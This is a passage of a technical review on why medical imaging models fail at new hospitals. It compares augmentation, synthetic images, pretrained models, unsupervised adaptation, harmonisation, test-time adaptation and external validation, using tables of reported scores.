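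The proposed fix is to discard healthy patients from the collection where the disease is rarer until it is equally common in both. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this would mean discarding about four fifths of the NIH images. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had made results worse, balancing improved on simple pooling in 45, but training on a single hospital's data was still better in 14. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images. Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, which balances the collections without discarding anything.

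Segmentation may be less vulnerable than classification, because knowing the hospital does not reveal where a lesion is. *Automatic segmentation of spinal cord lesions in MS* describes a model trained at one hospital and then retrained with scans from a second. The added scans did not reduce its performance at the first hospital.

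## Comparative tests of augmentation, synthetic images and large pretrained models

Images from more hospitals are hard to obtain, and the chest X-ray experiments show that adding them can make a model worse. Developers can also add variety to the training data without collecting images from another hospital, by altering existing images (augmentation), generating synthetic ones or starting from a large model pretrained on other collections.

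### Stacked changes to real images

Augmentation randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels, so a network cannot rely on any property that the alterations keep changing. *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?* (2019) introduced BigAug, the augmentation method already tried on the spinal cord scans. BigAug applies a sequence of nine random alterations, including blur, to each image.

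A common way to change contrast is gamma correction, which raises every brightness value to a random power. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.71 with a power of 0.5 and 0.13 with a power of 3.

The BigAug paper tested its method on the prostate and left atrium in MRI and the left ventricle in ultrasound. With a large training set, BigAug did as well in unseen domains as leading fully supervised models. *AADG* (2022), a paper on retinal images, also reports that ordinary image transformations are very effective across medical datasets, unlike on everyday photographs.

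Li and colleagues had less success with spinal cord grey matter, where BigAug helped at Zurich but made results worse at London until they tuned it. They argue that it is hard to choose the right type and strength of augmentation for each task. The small size of the grey matter is a likely reason for the weaker results. The prostate and the heart's chambers are large and compact, so a little blur hardly affects where their edges appear. The same blur can merge the thin horns of the grey matter with the surrounding white matter, while the label still marks them as separate. BigAug's slight loss of accuracy on skin images more likely came from its changes to colour and sharpness.

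Extra augmentation also helps less when the baseline already includes a lot of it. In *SCIsegV2*, Naga Karthik, Valošek and colleagues (2024) trained nnU-Net to outline spinal cord injuries using scans from five sites, and held out two more. By default, nnU-Net already applies rotation, scaling, noise, blur and contrast changes during training. More aggressive augmentation, with sharpening, filtering and random patch replacement, improved the results only marginally.

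### Random convolutions

Changing the MRI sequence often reverses which of two tissues is brighter, which gamma correction cannot do.

A random convolution can reverse which of two tissues appears brighter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using untrained weights drawn at random for each image. With a kernel one pixel wide and a weight of −1.5, tissues with brightness 0.6 and 0.2 become −0.9 and −0.3, so the brighter tissue becomes the darker one. A kernel three pixels wide also changes the texture. Nothing moves by more than a few pixels, so the expert's outline still fits. Unlike the Fourier mixing used on the spinal cord scans, this method doesn't need images from a second hospital.

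RandConv, the original version, uses one random layer. Later versions chain several layers with a simple nonlinear step after each, then blend the result with the original image in a random proportion.

A random convolution applied to the whole image cannot make two identical-looking tissues look different. In the heart scans shown in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, the right ventricle resembles the left ventricle on MRI but the heart muscle on CT. The paper's method, SRCSM, therefore applies a different random convolution to each labelled structure. This creates an abrupt change at every label border, which the network could use to find the outline, so SRCSM blurs the borders between the altered regions.

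The table gives Dice scores for four abdominal organs when a model is trained on one type of scan and tested on the other:

| Method | CT to MRI | MRI to CT |
|---|---|---|
| RandConv (one random layer) | 0.807 | 0.766 |
| BigAug | 0.834 | 0.775 |
| CSDG (several random layers) | 0.863 | 0.804 |
| SLAug (a random brightness curve for each structure) | 0.886 | 0.831 |
| SRCSM | 0.895 | 0.876 |

All the scores except SRCSM's come from earlier papers, and SRCSM also matches the brightness of each test image to the training set. The ranking of the methods is also unstable. When CSDG and SLAug were rerun for the SRCSM paper with another MRI collection as the source, CSDG scored 0.888 on the same CT scans and SLAug only 0.809.

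A harder test shows which part of a domain shift random contrast can remove. The team trained on still images of the whole heart and tested on cine MRI, which films the beating heart in slices at a different angle. The Dice scores below are for the relaxed phase of the heartbeat:

| Training images | Ordinary augmentation | SRCSM |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.158 | 0.770 |
| MRI | 0.750 | 0.796 |

SRCSM removes most of the disadvantage of training on CT. But whichever source it starts from, the result is still more than 0.11 below the 0.910 scored by a model trained on cine MRI. Changing the contrast does little to correct differences in slice angle or anatomy.

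It also cannot correct differences in labelling. One abdominal MRI collection counts the renal pelvis, the cavity where urine collects, as part of the kidney, while the others leave it out. On a large CT collection, SRCSM trained on this MRI set scored 0.095 below a model trained on CT, but only 0.027 below when trained on the other MRI set.

### Drawing images from label maps

SynthSeg, a method for brain MRI, trains without real scans. It starts from label maps, which label each voxel with a structure. For each training image, it fills every structure with a random brightness, then varies the orientation and resolution. White matter may be bright and the surrounding fluid dark in one image, and the reverse in the next. Because the settings are drawn from a uniform distribution, the training data don't favor any contrast or any real scanner.

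Bédard, Naga Karthik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards contrast-agnostic soft segmentation of the spinal cord*, describe SynthSeg as the state of the art for brain scans of any contrast. They retrained it for the spinal cord with labels for the cord, the fluid around it, the vertebrae and the discs, but the results were too poor to compare with those of other methods. The synthetic images can include only labelled structures, while a real scan of the neck and chest also shows nerve roots, muscles, lungs and the heart.

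### One spinal cord model for six kinds of MRI scan

Bédard and colleagues took a different approach for the spinal cord. Doctors use the cord's cross-sectional area to track tissue loss, but it measures about 8% larger on T2-weighted than on T1-weighted scans, two standard types of MRI, partly because the border between the cord and the surrounding fluid looks different. For a cord of 75 mm², the difference is 6 mm², which could hide or mimic disease.

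Earlier tools learned this bias from their labels, because people had outlined each type of scan separately, so Bédard and colleagues gave every scan of a person the same label. They used six types of scan from each of 243 healthy volunteers and trained on the scans of 145 of them. They outlined the cord in each scan with an older program, DeepSeg, corrected clear mistakes by hand, then aligned and averaged each person's six outlines. In the resulting *soft label*, a voxel inside four of the six outlines gets a value of about 0.67 instead of 0 or 1. Fractional values also suit voxels at the edge, which contain both cord and fluid.

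A U-Net then learned to predict these values with a loss that penalises small errors more heavily in the cord than in the background. With the published settings, the loss for an error e below 0.5 is

8 × ln(1 + e^(2.1 − y))

where y is the soft label. An error of 0.1 costs 0.06 in the background (y = 0), 0.20 where y = 0.5 and 0.61 in the middle of the cord (y = 1). The Dice loss has no such feature, and Bédard and colleagues argue that it stops improving the border once most of the cord is right.

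On 49 other volunteers, the model's area differed from the shared label's by 1.64 mm² on average. Its measurements also varied less between scan types than those of the older tools. DeepSeg's varied most, followed by those of models trained on separate labels, including one trained with BigAug. Two versions of nnU-Net trained on the shared labels, rounded to 0 or 1, came close to the new model, which suggests that much of the improvement came from sharing the labels. Some bias remained. Area still differed significantly between 8 of the 15 pairs of scan types, compared with 14 of 15 for a similar network trained on separate labels.

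Agreement between scan types does not prove accuracy, because the volunteers' true cord areas are unknown and the shared label is an average of biased outlines. A model trained to match one label per person will tend to produce similar areas across scan types even if those areas are wrong.

Three collections from other hospitals provide a harder test. The first has T2-weighted scans of injured cords. The second, which includes patients with multiple sclerosis, and the third, which includes patients with compressed nerve roots, use types of scan absent from the training data. The table gives Dice scores:

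| Model | Injury | Multiple sclerosis | Compressed nerve roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Same network, separate labels and Dice-based loss | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| One model for each type of scan | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| BigAug | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| nnU-Net (3D) | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

Training on all six types of scan together clearly helped, since the model specialised in the nearest type failed on the last collection. The soft labels and the new loss matter less here, because the model in the second row does nearly as well without them. They also cannot explain nnU-Net's failure on the multiple sclerosis scans. A more likely reason seems to be that Bédard and colleagues cropped every scan around its centre, where the cord usually lies.

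The models rank differently on volume error. The new model underestimated the cord's volume by 16% in the injured patients and overestimated it by 7% and 3% in the other two collections. BigAug underestimated it by an average of 6%, 2% and 3%, respectively. The experts' outlines again started from DeepSeg, so these errors partly reflect a difference in labelling convention. Even so, the model with the best Dice score may not be the least biased when a hospital measures cord area on its own scanner.

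### Pretrained segmentation models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the object a user marks with a click or a box. Several groups have adapted it to medical images, hoping that its broad training would help it segment images from new hospitals.

The SRCSM paper compares some of these adaptations on prostate MRI from six centres. Each model was trained on data from one centre and tested on the other five. The average Dice score was 0.670 for MedSAM, 0.702 for SAMed, 0.790 for DeSAM and 0.882 for SRCSM. CSDG, which uses random convolutions and no SAM, scored 0.701. Large-scale pretraining alone therefore gave no advantage over augmentation.

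SRCSM's lead is harder to interpret. The scores for the other methods come from the DeSAM paper, whereas SRCSM was tested in three dimensions on scans cropped tightly around a landmark near the middle of the organ, which makes the organ much easier to find. Some of SRCSM's 0.09 lead over DeSAM may come from this preparation.

### Frozen models on blood cells from four laboratories

A cheaper way to use a large model is to freeze it, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on its features. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen models this way on white blood cells. They trained each classifier on 70% of the 10,298 images in one collection, Acevedo, and tested it on the rest and on three other collections. The score is the F1 score averaged over five cell types. The table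 shows five of the models and a small network trained from scratch:

| Model | Pretraining images | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
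| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 models scored at least 0.98 on Acevedo and lost between 29% and 75% of that score on the other collections. The Acevedo scores are so close together that they are little help in predicting which model will transfer. DinoBloom-L ranked first on Acevedo and tenth on MLL23. It does somewhat better at the higher resolution it was designed for, but still worse than RedDino. The Acevedo scores may also be too high, because images from one patient could be in both the training and test sets.

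Pretraining helped greatly on MLL23 and Raabin, where the small network did worst, but on Matek the small network beat 10 of the 15 pretrained models.

DinoBloom's pretraining had included all three target collections, though without this classifier's labels. After the change of laboratory, its two larger versions still recognised only 16 to 20% of lymphocytes and misclassified many as neutrophils, while DINOv2-B recognised 82%. DinoBloom's features barely changed when stain and colour were altered artificially, so this kind of test did not predict its performance after a real change of equipment.

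Calibration worsened as badly as accuracy. The expected calibration error rose from 0.004 on Acevedo to an average of 0.35 on the other collections, mostly because the classifiers were confident in wrong predictions. Dividing the raw outputs by a number fitted on Acevedo reduced the error only to 0.32, while fitting that number on labelled images from the target collection reduced it to 0.07. A laboratory could therefore remove much of the overconfidence, but only with labelled cells of its own, and doing so would not correct any misclassified cells.

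### Tuning every method

A new method can look good because its inventors spent more effort on it than on the baseline. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using the same strong augmentation and tuning the main setting for every method except nnU-Net, which they ran with its defaults.

MaskGen builds on anatomix, a 3D network pretrained entirely on synthetic images. Anatomix produces features that change little between scanners, and MaskGen gives a U-Net both these features and the original image. During training, MaskGen hides each input channel at random, because a network that always receives the image tends to rely on it and make little use of the features.

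The table gives Dice scores after each kind of shift. GIN alters images with random convolutions, and IPA varies the alteration across each image.

| Shift | nnU-Net | Ordinary training | GIN | GIN + IPA | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, CT to MRI | 0.480 | 0.574 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.675 |
| Brain tumour, new MRI sequence | 0.355 | 0.389 | 0.299 | 0.447 | 0.462 |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.179 | 0.376 | 0.478 |
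| Abdomen, new contrast phase | 0.301 | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.460 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.647 | 0.658 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 0.716 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.841 | 0.847 |

When the hospital changed, the best method scored only 0.017 higher than ordinary training, while ordinary training scored 0.114 higher than nnU-Net. Differences in augmentation and other routine choices can therefore affect results far more than the method a paper proposes. The large gains occurred when the type of scan changed. Random convolutions gave unreliable results when GIN applied them evenly across the image and much better results when IPA varied them, which fits the reasoning behind SRCSM.

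Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With only five training patients, the prostate score at new hospitals was 0.278 with ordinary training and 0.642 with MaskGen. On abdominal scans, hiding channels raised the validation score from 0.235 to 0.536.

Diaz and colleagues support the title's claim about invariance with a short proof. They assume that, in every domain, the image contains useful information that the stable features lack. It follows that the best possible model for each domain uses both. But the best model may differ between domains. If tumours are bright at one hospital and dark at another, brightness is useful at each, yet a rule learned at the first hospital is wrong at the second. The proof therefore shows that discarding the image loses useful information, but not that a model trained in one domain can use that information in another. In the experiments, models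 generally could do so. With the best hiding rate, the combined input beat the features alone on all six validation sets, by 0.005 to 0.059.

Equal tuning also has limits. Diaz and colleagues searched over one setting per method, and an augmentation pipeline that suits ordinary training may interfere with a method like GIN, which is itself a form of augmentation. The validation scores are also close to the test scores after the shift (0.674 and 0.675 for MaskGen on abdominal scans), so the validation scans may well have come from the target domain, which a real developer would not have access to. MaskGen does not seem to depend on these scans, since one fixed hiding rate for all six tasks still outperformed the tuned alternatives. A benchmark also cannot identify the best method for a hospital whose shift it does not include. GIN scored 0.158 higher than ordinary training on one shift and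 0.090 lower on another.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Photographs of the retina are a common test for domain generalisation, with five grades of diabetic eye disease. Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026), in *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, list accuracy on four public collections when each is left out of training. All the methods in the table except GenEval are trained without expert knowledge:

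| Method | APTOS | EyePACS | Messidor | Messidor-2 | Average | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.485 | 0.707 | 0.627 | 0.695 | 0.629 | |
| MMD matching | 0.493 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 0.696 | 0.631 | 0.3 |
| CDANN (trained to hide the domain) | 0.481 | 0.731 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.596 | 0.9 |
| SD-ViT | 0.465 | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.2 |
| SPSD-ViT | 0.516 | 0.733 | 0.640 | 0.729 | 0.655 | 0.09 |
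| GenEval | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.677 | 0.796 | 0.760 | |

The paper concludes from the p-values that none of the four established methods significantly improves on pooled training. This understates the evidence for SPSD-ViT, which outperforms pooled training on all four collections, by 0.013 to 0.034. A paired t-test on those four differences gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the gain is probably real, though small.

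Banerjee and colleagues built GenEval by fine-tuning about 2% of the parameters in MedGemma-4B, a four-billion-parameter medical model for images and text. They also added written findings based on ophthalmologists' rules and a lesion detector. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.2% as they removed findings that the detector could not identify reliably.

The comparison does not show how much of GenEval's lead comes from the expert rules, because the other methods lacked both the rules and GenEval's large pretrained model. That model's pretraining data may have included public retinal photographs. Banerjee and colleagues also used unlabelled images from the target collections to choose which findings to keep, which strict domain generalisation does not allow.

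When trained on EyePACS alone, GenEval averaged 66.2% accuracy on six other collections, compared with 50.7% for DECO, an earlier single-source method. More than half of this lead came from one collection, FGADR, where DECO's accuracy was 9.9%. Picking one of the five grades at random would give 20%, so FGADR probably has a very different mix of grades or a different grading convention, and a better image model would not necessarily correct for either.

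### A shift that image changes cannot imitate

Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026), in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, likewise report that leading single-source methods fail on retinopathy, and also describe two clinical applications. In one, a model was trained to find epileptic tissue in brain scans from a hospital in Phoenix and tested in North Carolina. Combining a neural network with neurologists' rules gave an accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 83.8% for the rules alone and 64.5% for a pretrained network alone. When trained in North Carolina and tested in Phoenix, the combination reached only 75.0%.

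The other application predicts coronary artery disease from images of exercise electrocardiograms (ECGs). The first version was trained on 1,000 Mayo Clinic patients from 2010. On other patients from that year, 79% of its positive results and 82% of its negative results were correct. On 92 patients from 2025, the figures were 46% and 49%. The predictions had become worthless, because disease was about as common among patients with a negative result (51%) as among those with a positive result.

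The cause was a change in how doctors selected patients for angiography, the X-ray examination that confirms the disease. Before 2012, they referred patients only if the ECG showed ST depression, a well-known sign. Later they also referred patients without it, some of whom had the disease. Changing the contrast or sharpness of the 2010 images could not have added these patients to the data. A version of the model guided by cardiologists, which used five chosen leads at peak exercise, was right for 75% of positive and 76% of negative results in 2025.

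## Experiments with unlabelled images from the new hospital

A hospital that acquires a model usually has thousands of its own scans in an archive, but no expert outlines for them. The scans show the contrast, noise and resolution of the hospital's images and the range of anatomy among its patients, which developers have to guess when they rely on augmentation. Without outlines, however, the scans don't show which pixels an expert would call a lesion.

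### A second network that identifies the hospital

Kamnitsas, Baumgartner and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks*, brought adversarial training to medical image segmentation. They attached a second network, the discriminator, which receives the segmentation network's features and learns to tell source scans from target scans. The segmentation network then minimises

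segmentation loss − α × discriminator loss

The segmentation loss uses only labelled source scans. The total loss for the segmentation network subtracts α times the discriminator's loss, so it also falls when the discriminator does worse. A discriminator that can only guess between two equally common hospitals has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If α is 0.05, raising the discriminator's loss from 0.10 to 0.69 lowers the total by about 0.03.

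Kamnitsas and colleagues used 61 patients with brain injuries as the source and 41 patients scanned on a different machine as the target. Both groups had four types of MRI scan in common. The fifth type was a gradient-echo scan in the source group and a related scan, more sensitive to bleeding, in the target group. The researchers used half of the target patients for training and the other half for testing, then swapped the halves.

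| Training data | Dice score at the target |
|---|---|
| Labelled source, all five scan types | 0.157 |
| Labelled source, four shared types | 0.597 |
| Labelled source and unlabelled target, all five types | 0.627 |
| Labelled target only, all five types | 0.635 |
| Labelled source and labelled target, all five types | 0.665 |

Adaptation raised the score from 0.157 to 0.627 with the same five inputs. Leaving out the mismatched scan type gave most of that gain without any adaptation. The remaining gain of 0.03 may partly come from the extra scan type, which the model in the second row did not use.

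The discriminator can also tell the hospitals apart by differences in disease rather than differences in scanner. Developers often train segmentation networks on extra patches of lesion, because lesions are small. They cannot do this for target scans without labels, so a discriminator could identify source patches by the amount of lesion in them. Kamnitsas and colleagues avoided this by giving the discriminator randomly chosen patches from both hospitals. Random patches do not help if injuries are more severe at the new hospital, because matching the features then means removing some of the information about the injury.

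Adversarial training can lower segmentation scores even when there is no scanner difference to remove. In *Semi-Supervised Brain Lesion Segmentation with an Adapted Mean Teacher Model* (2019), all the stroke scans came from one machine, yet two adversarial methods scored lower than the ordinary network they were built on. The paper suggests that adversarial learning may have wrongly altered the lesion outlines.

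The effect also depends on where in the network the developer removes scanner information. Preložnik and Špiclin (2026), in *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, trained nnU-Net on 40 brain scans from two scanners and penalised features that revealed the scanner, but only in the deepest three of its six encoder stages. They call this domain adaptation, although it uses no target images and is domain generalisation in the sense used here. The table gives Dice scores on 103 scans from three other collections:

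| Method | MSSEG | MSLJ | ISBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.588 | 0.523 | 0.609 |
| Earlier method of removing scanner information | 0.564 | 0.501 | 0.588 |
| New method | 0.635 | 0.574 | 0.674 |
| LST-AI, trained on 491 cases | 0.659 | 0.742 | 0.609 |

The earlier method did worse than plain nnU-Net on all three collections. The new one did better, but probably not because it removed information about the scanner from the network. After training, small classifiers could still identify the scanner with 100% accuracy from the features of the first three stages, which a U-Net copies to its output path. The new method also marked more lesions of every kind. On MSSEG, it found 70% of real lesions, up from 62%, but 38% of the lesions it predicted were false, up from 28%. LST-AI, which also uses a second type of MRI scan, did far better on MSLJ, so more training data may sometimes help more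 than either method.

### The mean teacher

Perone, Ballester and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for medical imaging segmentation with self-ensembling*, used a different method on the spinal cord grey matter scans from the 2016 challenge. It trains two copies of one network. The student learns from labelled source scans in the usual way. The teacher does not learn from data at all. After each training step, its weights move slightly towards the student's:

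teacher weights = a × old teacher weights + (1 − a) × student weights

With a = 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last thousand steps, so its predictions are steadier. Both networks outline the same unlabelled target scans, and the student's loss is

segmentation loss on source scans + γ × difference between the two predictions on target scans

Roca, Daouairi and colleagues (2026), in *ISLA*, report that the mean teacher improved accuracy at the target centre in the grey matter study. They then tested it on a much larger scale, with strokes. They compare the student's and teacher's probability maps using the mean squared difference. They also randomly change the brightness and noise in the student's copy of each scan, so the student learns to give the same outline despite these changes.

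They trained on 1,515 labelled scans from public collections and 1,505 unlabelled scans from 20 hospitals in northern France, then tested on 590 other patients from the same 20 hospitals. These are median scores:

| Model | Dice score | Share of lesion found | Share of marked voxels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.740 |
| ISLA, without target scans | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.764 |
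| ISLA with the mean teacher | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.743 |

The gain from 0.772 to 0.781 is statistically significant but small for 1,505 extra scans. Roca and colleagues suggest that their strong augmentation had already dealt with much of the shift. Most of the improvement was on faint lesions, which matter early in a stroke. For the 28 patients whose lesions were outlined by two radiologists, the radiologists' outlines matched each other more closely than any model's outlines matched the reference.

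The mean teacher does not force the two hospitals' features to match, so it is less likely to mistake differences between patients for differences between scanners. That was useful here, because the typical lesion in the test patients was about twice as large as in the training collections. But like Yao's exchange of pseudo-labels, the method can reward agreement on a wrong answer. If the teacher gives a pixel inside a lesion a probability of 0.1 and the student correctly gives it 0.9, the squared difference is 0.64. The student can reduce this to zero by changing its own prediction to 0.1. The teacher then averages in the student's new weights, which reinforces the error.

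### Pretraining on the new device's images

A model can also learn from unlabelled target images before it is trained on labelled ones. *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on ultrasound images of children's wrists, with 16,865 labelled training frames from one portable probe and 22,289 unlabelled frames from another that produced blurrier images.

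Zhou and colleagues pretrained two networks on the unlabelled frames. They trained one to fill in hidden patches covering 60% of each image, and the other to recognise two altered versions of the same frame as a pair. They then used the labelled frames to train both networks to outline bone, and combined the networks' predictions. Hospitals using this method need to exchange only network weights, not images.

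On 318 frames from 17 children scanned with the new probe, the Dice score was 0.661 without target images and 0.722 with the full method. A model trained on 2,206 labelled frames from the new probe scored 0.780, so pretraining closed about half of the gap. The score on the old probe's images also rose slightly, from 0.847 to 0.854.

That second improvement suggests that some of the benefit came from seeing more wrist ultrasound of any kind. The network without target images was pretrained on everyday photographs, and the study did not test one pretrained on unlabelled frames from the old probe, which would separate this effect from the benefit of seeing images from the new probe. An experienced sonographer outlined the source frames and a medical student outlined the target frames, so part of the remaining gap may also be annotation shift, which unlabelled images cannot correct.

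### Harmonising images or measurements

Harmonisation changes the model's input or output to resemble data from the source, without changing the model. *Histogram matching* replaces each brightness value in the new scan with the value of the same rank in a reference scan, so the brightest 1% of voxels take the values of the reference's brightest 1%. This works well if the two scans contain similar amounts of each tissue. If lesions are the brightest tissue and fill 1% of the reference brain but 5% of the new patient's, four fifths of the patient's lesion tissue gets the brightness of normal tissue.

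*Image translation* trains a network to redraw target scans in the style of source scans. Usually no patient has had both scans, so the network is trained only to make its outputs, as a group, resemble the source images. If tumours are common at the target and rare at the source, removing some tumours improves the match, and in the opposite case the network could add them. Preložnik and Špiclin warn that translation may alter or invent anatomical details, which is a particular problem for lesions, but they did not measure how often this happens.

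They did test milder corrections. Evening out the brightness, removing noise and cutting away everything except the brain lowered nnU-Net's Dice score by 0.016 to 0.069 on all three new collections. They suspect that such corrections can remove signs of lesions along with the scanner's effects.

*ComBat* is a statistical method that researchers often apply to measurements, such as the volume of the thalamus. It assumes that a measurement y is

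y = a + bx + γ + δe

Here a + bx is the value expected from characteristics x, such as age, and e is the patient's own deviation from it. The scanner adds a shift γ and stretches the deviations by a factor δ. The corrected measurement removes both:

y* = (y − a − bx − γ)/δ + a + bx

Suppose the expected thalamus volume for a patient's age is 14.0 mL, and the scanner adds 0.5 mL (γ) and multiplies deviations from the expected volume by 1.25 (δ). ComBat corrects a reading of 15.5 mL to (15.5 − 14.0 − 0.5)/1.25 + 14.0 = 14.8 mL. When a scanner has few patients, its γ and δ are uncertain, so ComBat moves the estimates for each measurement towards that scanner's average over all measurements.

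ComBat can also remove differences caused by disease. If a disease shrinks the thalamus by 2 mL and affects 10% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another, the average volumes differ by 0.6 mL even on identical scanners. Unless x includes the diagnosis, ComBat treats this difference as a scanner effect, and a patient at the second hospital then measures about 0.6 mL larger than an identical patient at the first. Researchers can include the diagnosis in x, but a hospital that is measuring the thalamus to make the diagnosis does not have it yet.

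### Adjusting a model as scans arrive

Test-time adaptation needs no archive of target scans. The simplest kind changes only the network's normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the source, and a new scanner doubles every value. A source value of 12 is normalised to (12 − 10)/2 = 1. On the new scanner that value is 24, which the source statistics would normalise to (24 − 10)/2 = 7. Using the new scans' mean of 20 and standard deviation of 4 gives (24 − 20)/4 = 1, the same as at the source.

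A change in prevalence distorts this correction. If a feature is 1 in diseased patients and 0 in healthy ones, normalisation turns the 1 into 3.0 when 10% of patients are diseased but into 1.2 when 40% are, even though the scanner and the appearance of the disease are the same. Small batches cause the same problem because the proportion of diseased patients in them varies by chance. In a clinic where 10% of patients are diseased, a batch of four contains no diseased patients 66% of the time, and the rest of the time at least a quarter of the batch is diseased.

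Other methods also adjust some weights to improve a score that requires no labels. TENT makes predictions more confident by reducing their entropy, which is 0.67 for a pixel with a probability of 0.6 and 0.33 for one with 0.9. Entropy does not depend on whether a prediction is right, so wrong predictions become more confident too.

*Progressive Test Time Energy Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the shape of a segmentation network's outlines to adapt the network to a new hospital. A small second network, trained on source data, scores each 16 × 16 pixel patch of an outline and gives implausible patches a high "energy". Its training examples of bad outlines come from source images altered to make the segmentation network fail. At the new hospital, the second network stays fixed, and the segmentation network's normalisation layers change over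 ten steps to lower the energy of its outlines. The method restores the original weights after each batch, so errors cannot build up across batches.

The table gives Dice scores for networks trained on one MRI collection, M&M, and used to outline the heart's left ventricle in scans from another, ACDC. CoTTA trains the model on its own averaged predictions, and TEA is an earlier energy-based method.

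| Adaptation | U-Net | MedNeXt | SwinUNETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 | 0.876 | 0.885 |
| TENT | 0.527 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| CoTTA | 0.528 | 0.847 | 0.881 |
| TEA | 0.567 | 0.840 | 0.879 |
| Energy of the outline | 0.600 | 0.881 | 0.885 |

Adaptation helped the U-Net, which was failing, and did little for the two networks that already worked. Three of the four methods made those two worse. Replacing the U-Net with a different network, without adaptation, improved the score far more than adapting the U-Net with any of the methods. This was an extreme case, and for some other pairs of collections the energy method improved the score more than changing the network would have.

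Zhang and colleagues also used the spinal cord scans from the 2016 challenge, training on London or Vanderbilt and testing on other sites. Their method averaged 0.809 over six transfers, compared with 0.773 for TEA and 0.621 for TENT. The target was probably the whole cord, because the paper describes the task only as spinal cord segmentation, and the score of 0.953 from London to Vanderbilt is higher than the experts' agreement with their own majority vote on grey matter. The scores are therefore not comparable with the earlier grey matter results. The test sets have only 6 to 36 slices per site. The comparison ranks the methods but includes no unadapted network, so it doesn't show how much any of them helped.

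On the same scans, with London as the source, the method surprisingly scored higher at Zurich when it adapted to one slice at a time (0.835) than to batches of four (0.777). A slice has over 20,000 pixels, so even one provides plenty of values for the normalisation statistics. Small batches are probably riskier in classification, where the mix of diagnoses in a batch matters more.

The energy score also misses some errors. Zhang and colleagues adapted a network trained on two-chamber ultrasound views of the heart to four-chamber views. Adaptation refined the outline when the network had found the right chamber, but it could not correct the mistake when the network had outlined the wrong one, presumably because the wrong chamber also has a plausible shape.

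### Labelling some target cases instead

A hospital can also have an expert draw outlines on some of its scans, then either continue training the model on them (fine-tuning) or add them to the source data and retrain. These labelled scans reflect the hospital's labelling convention as well as its scanner, so training on them can also correct annotation shift.

In the brain injury study by Kamnitsas and colleagues, adding labelled scans from about 20 target patients to the source data raised the Dice score from 0.597 to 0.665. Adding the same patients' scans without labels raised it to 0.627, less than half as much. Training on the labelled target scans alone gave 0.635, so the source data still helped. In the wrist study, labelled frames from 102 children also did better than a larger number of unlabelled ones. Neither study varied the number of labelled patients, so they do not show how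 few labelled patients would be enough.

Labelled cases are also the only direct way to check whether adaptation has helped. Suppose the change in Dice score after adaptation varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 20 labelled patients, the 95% margin of error for the average change is about 0.05. That is precise enough to detect a large failure, such as the drop of 0.06 that TEA caused for the heart muscle with MedNeXt. The hospital would need nearly 500 labelled patients to confirm an average gain of 0.009, the size of the improvement in the stroke study.

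## Testing finished models at other hospitals

In external validation, the developer finalizes the model before testing it on labelled cases from an institution that supplied no training data. As in a leave-one-domain-out test, the score reflects the combined effect of every kind of shift. Researchers usually compare it with the internal score, which comes from new patients at the institutions that supplied the training data.

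### Average losses in published studies

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 papers on deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 109 tested a model at another institution, and 77 gave internal and external scores that allow a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The average seems to combine Dice scores, AUCs and accuracies, so it is only a rough guide.

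*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered only diagnostic algorithms. Of the 86 it compared, 70 (81%) did worse on external data. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, performance fell by 0.10 or more for 21 algorithms, fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 21, changed by less than 0.05 for 40, and rose by 0.05 or more for four.

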